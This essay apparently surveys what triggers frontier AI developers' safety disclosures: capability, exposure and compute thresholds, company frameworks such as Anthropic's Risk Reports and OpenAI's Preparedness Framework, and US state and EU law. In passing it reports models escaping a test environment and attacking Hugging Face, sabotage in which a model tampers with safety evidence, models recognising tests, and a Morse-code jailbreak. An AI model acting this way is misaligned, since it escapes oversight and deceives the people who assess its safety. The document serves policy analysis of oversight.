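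One difficulty, Bommasani and colleagues note, is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and measure abilities once training ends, but can't measure a model's impact until people are using it. By then it is too late to require, say, better records of the training data. But a developer could forecast its user numbers, and OpenAI surely knew that a model it was about to offer to free ChatGPT users would reach many people.

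Another difficulty is that some models do risky work without being publicly released. A company may give an unreleased model access to its code and computers, so the model has few users but wide permissions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on these models too, including their use in AI research. It says this could intensify the race between companies, but argues that the risk is minimal compared with the benefit of outside oversight.

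IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at both companies were worried about controlling unreleased models. Those claims are anonymous and second-hand, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI has also said that two models it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Disclosure could still be tied to deployment if "deployment" includes the developer's own use.

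### A common minimum for every model

A law could instead require the same basic facts about every base model, regardless of its capability. Perault proposes this in *AI Model Facts* on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a financial interest in light rules. Developers of base models would publish a short fact sheet with the release date, the training data cutoff, the supported languages, the company's headquarters location, links to the terms of service, and possibly scores on established benchmarks. They would update it when something important changed. Startups that adapt another company's model would be exempt, since they may not know how the original developer trained it.

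Perault's main worry is cost, since startups may have no lawyer or compliance team and mistakes in a mandatory disclosure can bring penalties. He also argues that broader mandates would often violate the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and report their products' risks to children. Perault thinks a requirement that developers speculate about future dangers from AI would fail for similar reasons. A requirement to disclose existing test results looks easier to defend, although courts may not see every safety benchmark as uncontroversial.

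The fact sheet leaves out nearly everything the dispute over GPT-4.1 was about. It has no entry for jailbreaks, hazardous capabilities, safeguards or outside review. A buyer would have learned of GPT-4.1's poor StrongReject score only if that test counted as an established benchmark.

Still, unlike a capability threshold, a common minimum doesn't require anyone to decide first which models are dangerous. It is also cheap. If a fact sheet costs 10,000 dollars and has a 1% chance of prompting a fix that halves the harm, it pays for itself once expected harm exceeds 2 million dollars. A law could also combine a minimum with scaling by requiring a few safety scores for every model and a full system card for more capable ones.

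### When detail helps attackers

Another objection is that a capable model may call for less public detail. A report can help an attacker by describing a working jailbreak or how testers got a dangerous answer out of a model. Researchers call this an information hazard.

The best-known case of withholding is GPT-4. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was to keep competitors from quickly copying OpenAI's work. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could more easily do harm.

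It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company withholds details about a model for safety or for profit. If a rival can copy a powerful model, more people gain access to its abilities, possibly without good safeguards. Secrecy about how to build the model therefore protects both the public and the company's profits. Sutskever's own account suggests that safety was the lesser motive in 2023.

OpenAI was less open about how it built GPT-4, but it included a substantial system card on the model's risks in the report and promised to share further technical details with some third parties. More capable models can need both more disclosure and more secrecy if these apply to different information. However, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that missing details about how a model was built make it harder to audit and make comparisons between generations less reliable.

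The calculation can also include the risk that a report helps attackers. With the earlier numbers, a report lowers expected harm by 5%. If its details help attackers enough to raise harm by slightly more than 5%, the benefit disappears, whether H is 10 million dollars or 10 billion. Larger stakes therefore justify spending more on a report, but they do not justify publishing a dangerous detail, because the damage from that detail grows with the stakes too. Whether to publish a detail should depend on how much it helps defenders compared with attackers.

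Often the useful part and the dangerous part can be separated. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing general information about risks, while giving the people who can repair a specific vulnerability advance notice before describing it in public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of release for research material:

- full publication;
- publication with the dangerous parts removed and the reason recorded;
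- sharing with vetted researchers who can repeat the work;
- registering now that something is being withheld and why, and releasing it when the risk has fallen.

Kolt and colleagues propose tailoring disclosure to the recipient. Governments would receive everything, including the model's design and current training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. To prevent free-riding, a developer would have to share its own information to receive any from others.

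Outside testers may need details that would be unsafe to publish. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), information about a system's configuration can help them tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed to refuse. Only a lack of knowledge is evidence of what a thief could do with the model. But every additional recipient is another place the information could leak from.

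Confidential reporting is useful only if the recipients can act on what they learn. Kolt and colleagues say recipients need good security, technical skill, independence and, if they are governments, the legal power to respond. They warn that governments will need time to develop these capacities. According to Bommasani and colleagues, citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms. A system that informs only officials therefore misses some of the best chances to fix those harms.

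Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse for disclosing little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk. Under this policy, the developer decides what the notice contains and makes no commitment to publish test reports. A developer could also announce only that an outside review took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the public would not learn from such an announcement what the reviewers found or whether the developer dealt with it.

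*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a useful safeguard for research papers. A confidential panel would examine withheld material and check that it is really too sensitive to publish. If even the panel could not see the evidence, authors could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. The same rule would suit system cards, where developers could still withhold evidence but could not use it to reassure the public unless the panel had access to it.

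### Four possible triggers

Unless a rule requires a full report on every model, it needs a trigger, meaning a condition under which the developer must write one. Capability is the obvious choice, but the trigger could also be the size of the change from the last documented model, exposure, or the uncertainty of the test results. The case of GPT-4.1 shows how much the choice matters.

| Trigger | When the developer can assess it | Main gap | Would GPT-4.1 have needed a card? |
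|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | After training | Cheap, widely used models | No, on OpenAI's reading |
| Size of change | After comparing the two models | Gradual change, if each model is compared only with its predecessor | Yes, compared with GPT-4o |
| Exposure | By forecast before release, by count afterwards | Internal models, and open-weight models whose users nobody can count | Yes, by May 2025 at the latest |
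| Uncertainty of results | After testing | Dangerous models that everyone understands well | Unclear, since OpenAI published no dangerous-capability results |

A disclosure rule based on a capability level is easy to explain and fits the worry about severe misuse. It works best when the test closely matches the danger, for example when a rule about hacking uses a test of finding software flaws. Its weakness is that risk usually rises gradually, so a model just below the cut-off may be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

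Tying disclosure to the size of the change from the previous model comes closer to what a reader needs, because a new report on a nearly identical model would mostly repeat the old one. Developers already reason this way in their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological tests, and cites this as support for leaving Opus 5.5 below the next threshold.

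But modest steps accumulate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that a later model, Mythos 5.2, was still below the same biological threshold, but complained that "the frog continues to boil". Graders estimated that the work experts did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The increase shows how much can change in a "modest" step, though it doesn't mean that the danger had nearly doubled, since none of the work scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

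A sensible rule would compare each model with the last one that had a full report, rather than with the previous release. Suppose each release raises expected harm by 10%, and a 25% increase triggers a report. The third release after a full report would have 33% more expected harm than the reported model and so need a new report, but comparing each model only with the previous release would never trigger one.

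The comparison should also include safety scores. Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Mythos 5.1 on many capability tests. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A disclosure trigger based only on new abilities would miss such a change.

Exposure is the only one of the four that directly identifies the efficient model in the invented example. Measures of exposure should count permissions as well as users, since an agent with access to a bank's network needs more scrutiny than a chatbot that writes birthday messages. For open-weight models, Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting figures from the websites that host them, because developers often can't track use.

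Uncertainty matters because a reassuring test result may be wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after release.

Uncertainty about a model's safeguards can change how much disclosure is warranted. In the invented example, the well-protected model's expected harm was only 5 million dollars, too little to justify a 1-million-dollar report. If its new safeguards turned out to be no better than the old ones, expected harm would be 50 million dollars. Once the chance of that exceeds one in three, average expected harm passes 20 million dollars and the report is worth its cost. A developer that relies on strong safeguards to justify a short report should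 therefore have to show that those safeguards work.

A real dispute over Mythos 5.2 has the same structure. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. In its earlier card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of development. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. Because the range includes a doubling, readers need the evidence more than they need Anthropic's conclusion.

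If developers had to disclose more when a model's risks were uncertain, they could avoid doing so by sounding confident. To prevent this, missing or weak tests would have to count as uncertainty, and someone outside the company would have to judge them. Longer reports don't necessarily help. Google published a 217-page safety report alongside a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and its assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. But thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) of often being unable to tell what the scores meant.

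Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, and recommend choosing each threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. A capability trigger suits reports on weapons and hacking, while an exposure trigger suits reports on jailbreaks, invented facts and bad advice. How a law combines these triggers matters as much as which ones it includes. If a model has to meet every condition, the law exempts both a cheap, popular model with ordinary abilities and a powerful one that only its developer uses. If any one condition is enough, both need a report, but developers also have to do more paperwork on models that turn out to be harmless.

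## What developers' own rules tie to capability

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that specify what triggers extra safety measures. These frameworks are voluntary, unlike the duties that some laws now impose. Most use capability thresholds, mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Reports are usually a by-product, but Anthropic has unusually detailed rules for them.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

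Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, deals only with catastrophic risks, such as existential threats, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that leaks a customer's login. A model like GPT-4.1 could fail every test that SplxAI ran without changing what the policy requires.

Anthropic publishes its main document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, whereas a system card accompanies a particular release. It also covers unreleased models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by acting against their developer's wishes or by automating research. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research inside Anthropic with full autonomy.

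Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The test for unreleased models is risk instead of capability. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of those two kinds. The next Risk Report covers models that meet neither test, if they are in its scope.

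The comparison includes models that Anthropic has analysed only in a system card. If every card contains such an analysis, the threshold rises with each release, so a series of small improvements might never require a separate analysis. The regular reports limit this problem, because released models can't go more than about six months without a new assessment of their combined risk.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and how well they work. It must assess the risk that remains, discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also review safeguards it changed, safety goals it missed, and models it began using internally between reports.

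Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. That section makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats. It also lists reasons the assessment might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

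Anthropic's experts draft these reports, and other staff criticise them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally receive the reports afterwards. Both must approve a report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the danger anyway. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

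Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, and they can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company's conclusions. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

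This makes some sense, since outsiders can check an unredacted report themselves. But Anthropic could heavily redact a report on a model just below the threshold without having to show the full version to any outside reviewer.

When a review is required, the reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They receive almost the whole report, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they think the public redactions are reasonable. Several reviewers can divide up the report if at least one of them sees each part.

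The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

"Dramatically" here means that overall capabilities improve at twice the normal rate. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and improve their algorithms threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year. The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

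In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this threshold is not met if progress from other sources slows and AI research only keeps the overall pace steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the trigger harder to apply because no one can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

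The threshold became a practical problem in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further, saying that from her reading of METR's findings and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

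In its system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" instead of on current models. He points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on Gizmodo, adds that in a filing on 2 November Anthropic had only warned that it might be approaching the threshold.

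It is unclear whether Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by February 2027, needs an outside review. The detailed rule applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not. In a summary table, the policy commits Anthropic to outside review at this threshold without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote, the table adds nothing to the detailed rules. Anthropic could resolve the doubt by commissioning a review anyway.

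Outside review also doesn't guarantee that the public can see the evidence. METR used internal data and staff interviews for a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss.

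Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to speed up. If he is right, the redactions reduce a real risk. But they also leave readers relying on METR's judgment about a matter on which Anthropic's own judgment is disputed.

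### The promise of sabotage risk reports

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them.

Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company wanted. Anthropic had therefore promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026.

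Sabotage here means a model secretly undermining the work it is given, for example by tampering with the training of its successor or with the evidence people use to judge its safety. The danger is greatest when a company relies heavily on a model and gives it wide access to its systems, even if few outsiders use it.

The promise was a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. It is hard to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher but much easier to compare it with Opus 4.5 on the same tests, so Anthropic could write the report without first answering the harder question. Comparing against a fixed model also prevents small improvements from adding up unreported.

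Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports. Version 3.4 has no separate rule for sabotage reports, although it requires Risk Reports to cover the same threat. If Risk Reports have replaced the earlier promise, readers now get a broader analysis, but not necessarily one for each new model that clearly exceeds Opus 4.5.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

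The other large developers also amend their frameworks, so the rules described below may have changed since the versions cited. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of hazardous capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

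In hacking, for example, a model that OpenAI rates High might automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One rated Critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily protected systems without human help. OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

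OpenAI's staff write two internal documents for these decisions. The Capabilities Report gives test results that help determine whether the model has reached a threshold. The Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model or its safeguards, but it decides when that is worthwhile.

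For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for its decision on deployment. It also promises information about safeguards if the model has reached the High capability level. It can summarise or redact any of this for safety or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI itself decides which releases are major and whether a model has reached High.

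The framework covers new releases that could plausibly reach a threshold that earlier reports do not address, which is the test OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1. It also covers important changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its parameters or letting customers train it further, if those changes make the older reports unreliable. OpenAI therefore recognises that a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable.

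### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets Critical Capability Levels in fields such as weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. Regular tests are meant to give early warning before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model publicly. For some levels in AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. The company does not have to publish the safety case.

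Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 mainly sets rules about release, based on how much a model would contribute to particular catastrophes involving hacking or chemical and biological weapons. Meta says it will not release a model that would significantly help someone cause one of these catastrophes, and will stop development if a model would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. Judging a model by what it adds fits the idea of marginal risk, but it gives Meta a strong reason to emphasise what criminals can already do without the model.

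xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual because its clearest numerical limits apply to behaviour instead of capability. With its safeguards in place, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, for example about biological weapons. It should also lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits could catch a less capable model that behaves badly, although a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. xAI wrote that it may publish several kinds of safety information and may redact it for public safety, national security or intellectual property. "May" commits it to very little.

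### A slightly better, much cheaper model

The table applies the Anthropic and OpenAI rules described above to a hypothetical update that is slightly better at coding than its predecessor and costs 80% less to use. In this example, the developer has already analysed the predecessor's risks, and the update has no plausible chance of reaching another threshold.

| How the developer uses the update | Anthropic | OpenAI, April 2025 rules |
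|---|---|---|
| Sells it to businesses | No separate analysis, but the next Risk Report covers it | No new report |
| Makes it the default for free users | The same | Probably no new report, since a larger audience is not one of the listed examples |
| Lets anyone download it | The same, but the Risk Report would have to reconsider the safeguards | A new report if the old ones no longer apply |
| Keeps it internal for large-scale, fully autonomous research | The next Risk Report covers it, and Anthropic may need a separate analysis within 30 days | No new report, unless it is a substantial advance in capability |

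Anthropic has an advantage here because its schedule guarantees some discussion of every released model, but it can discuss similar models together, so the update might get only a paragraph. OpenAI's rules better handle a change such as making the model's parameters downloadable. Neither company would have to write anything new just because ten times as many people were using the model.

The old promise about sabotage would give a different result. If the predecessor already clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, the update would too, and if it were a frontier model, it would need its own report despite improving only slightly on the predecessor.

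A small gain in capability matters more near a threshold. If a model's predecessor was just below OpenAI's High level for hacking, even a slightly better model might plausibly reach it and so needs new tests. The same improvement can require a long report for a model near the threshold and nothing for one far below it. This is defensible if the threshold marks a real change in danger, but not if the company chose it because it was a convenient round number.

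### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), checked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

The companies' frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Hardly any of them stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, named a capability level at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

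The lack of numerical limits weakens disclosure too. A company can publish a careful estimate of a model's risk, but readers can't tell whether it followed its own policy if it never said how much risk was too much.

These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company with a vague framework might still test its models well. The scores also depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. They predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, so they are little help in judging whether Risk Reports are an improvement.

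### Who applies the rules and who can change them

All of these frameworks leave the main decision to the developer. Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and OpenAI decides whether it has a "plausible" chance of reaching a threshold. Some judgment is unavoidable, because tests go out of date quickly and a rule based on one benchmark would be easy to game. But a developer has a reason to decide that a model doesn't meet these standards, because otherwise it has to write a report, delay a release or admit outside reviewers.

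Anthropic's November decision shows that companies sometimes give an inconvenient answer. Shortly before its shares began trading, the company told prospective investors that it had met a threshold linked to serious danger. Securities law may have encouraged that candour, since companies can be sued for misleading investors, a legal risk that system cards rarely carry.

A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance each year, but it checks whether the company followed its main procedures and doesn't judge the outcomes, so the review won't settle such disputes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a stronger check, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). He reports that the company has begun working with them and proposes that the law require them. They could see that a model was nearing a threshold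 without waiting for a finished report.

Developers can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The board must approve changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give anyone outside the company advance notice.

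Some revisions have loosened the rules. In 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum time between its main safety tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. In July 2026, it stopped promising the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 staff. Other revisions have tightened the rules. The Trust gained the power to request outside reviews in April, and in July Anthropic took on a duty to disclose every redaction.

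The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It feared that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The new policy in effect replaces some limits on Anthropic's behaviour with more reliance on public goals and a duty to explain its decisions in Risk Reports.

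GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, considers the new reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. GovAI prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and calls the policy a plan of action instead of a set of commitments. He argues that its central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

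The frameworks also pay little attention to efficiency and exposure, although Anthropic's is a partial exception. Its threshold for replacing researchers includes a cost limit. A model that could do all of their work at eight times their cost would not meet the threshold, but it would if its price halved, even without any new ability. The policy's rules on sabotage also consider how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. But these provisions concern the most severe risks, and neither the number of ordinary users nor the price they pay triggers a report.

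Even for internal use, a report may come too late to affect the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. The policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish its analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If it decided this on the first day of the wait, Anthropic could use the model to improve future ones for 16 days before publishing the analysis.

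## What laws tie to capability, compute and revenue

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A law can take away both powers, but it needs a trigger that a regulator can check. Legislators in three US states and the European Union have mainly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The states also use the developer's revenue, though neither compute nor revenue measures what a model can do.

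### Two tiers of duties in three US states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which the Illinois governor signed in July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

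The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This fixed threshold avoids the ambiguity in the dispute over GPT-4.1, because a model's legal status doesn't change when a competitor releases a better one.

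A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The term doesn't cover companies that only host or build on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

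| Duty in New York | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
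| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Because none of these is a safety result, the smaller developer's report is close to the fact sheet that Perault proposed for a16z. Developers in both tiers must publish by the day of release, and they can meet the requirement with a system card that contains the required information.

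California has the same split. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must file the basic report, whatever its revenue. Large developers must also report their catastrophic risk assessments to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with no earlier product could release the best model in the world and publish only the basic facts. The test also delays the fuller duties of a fast-growing developer. If its revenue rose from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028, those duties would start in 2029.

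New York's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that published nothing would break the law without risking these fines.

### Where capability enters the state laws

Large developers must describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. New York requires such thresholds but lets developers set the levels. It also leaves developers to explain when an updated model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. A new frontier model always needs a report, so a developer with something to hide has a reason to call its next release an update.

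The state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fuller report covers only catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) uses the same figures. A report that meets these laws can omit social bias, invented facts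 and jailbreaks with lesser consequences.

New York's definition also settles part of the dispute about marginal risk by excluding information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount dangerous instructions that are already in a library, but not those available only from a competitor's chatbot.

Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Summaries of internal-use assessments go to the state confidentially and are exempt from New York's public records law. Regulators may therefore learn about a powerful unreleased model while the public does not.

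From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditors check whether companies follow their own policies, as Transformer notes in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

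OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's training compute, so it is unclear whether these rules would have required a report. If training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would have had to summarise its catastrophic risk assessment by the day of release. That summary would have given readers some information about hacking and weapons, but not about the everyday faults SplxAI found.

### Europe's lower line and lighter route

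The EU AI Act's legal test is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception.

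The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. This lets regulators cover a small model that is powerful or very popular, but only if the Commission notices the model and decides to act. The three American laws have no similar provision.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

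A developer can show that it meets these extra duties by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that do so send the EU's AI Office a framework and, for each covered model, a Model Report on the risks and safeguards. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it can learn less from a long report under the EU code than from a short one under California's rules.

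The code has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer needs to establish three things about the new model:

- It creates no materially different way for the risk in question to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, behaviour, safeguards or conditions of use is likely to increase the risk.

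A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluation, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

This is a stricter form of OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have used deep research, a stronger model, as the reference model. But a model that is weaker overall can still fail the third condition. OpenAI would have had to explain GPT-4.1's poor StrongReject score if the model's safeguards mattered for a severe risk.

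The route is less useful for an update that is slightly better and much cheaper. If the reference model is the update's immediate predecessor, even a modest improvement on a relevant benchmark could disqualify the update. The code also treats the number of users as a possible source of risk, so a developer that expects a price cut to attract many more users should consider that increase too.

### Why compute is an imperfect stand-in

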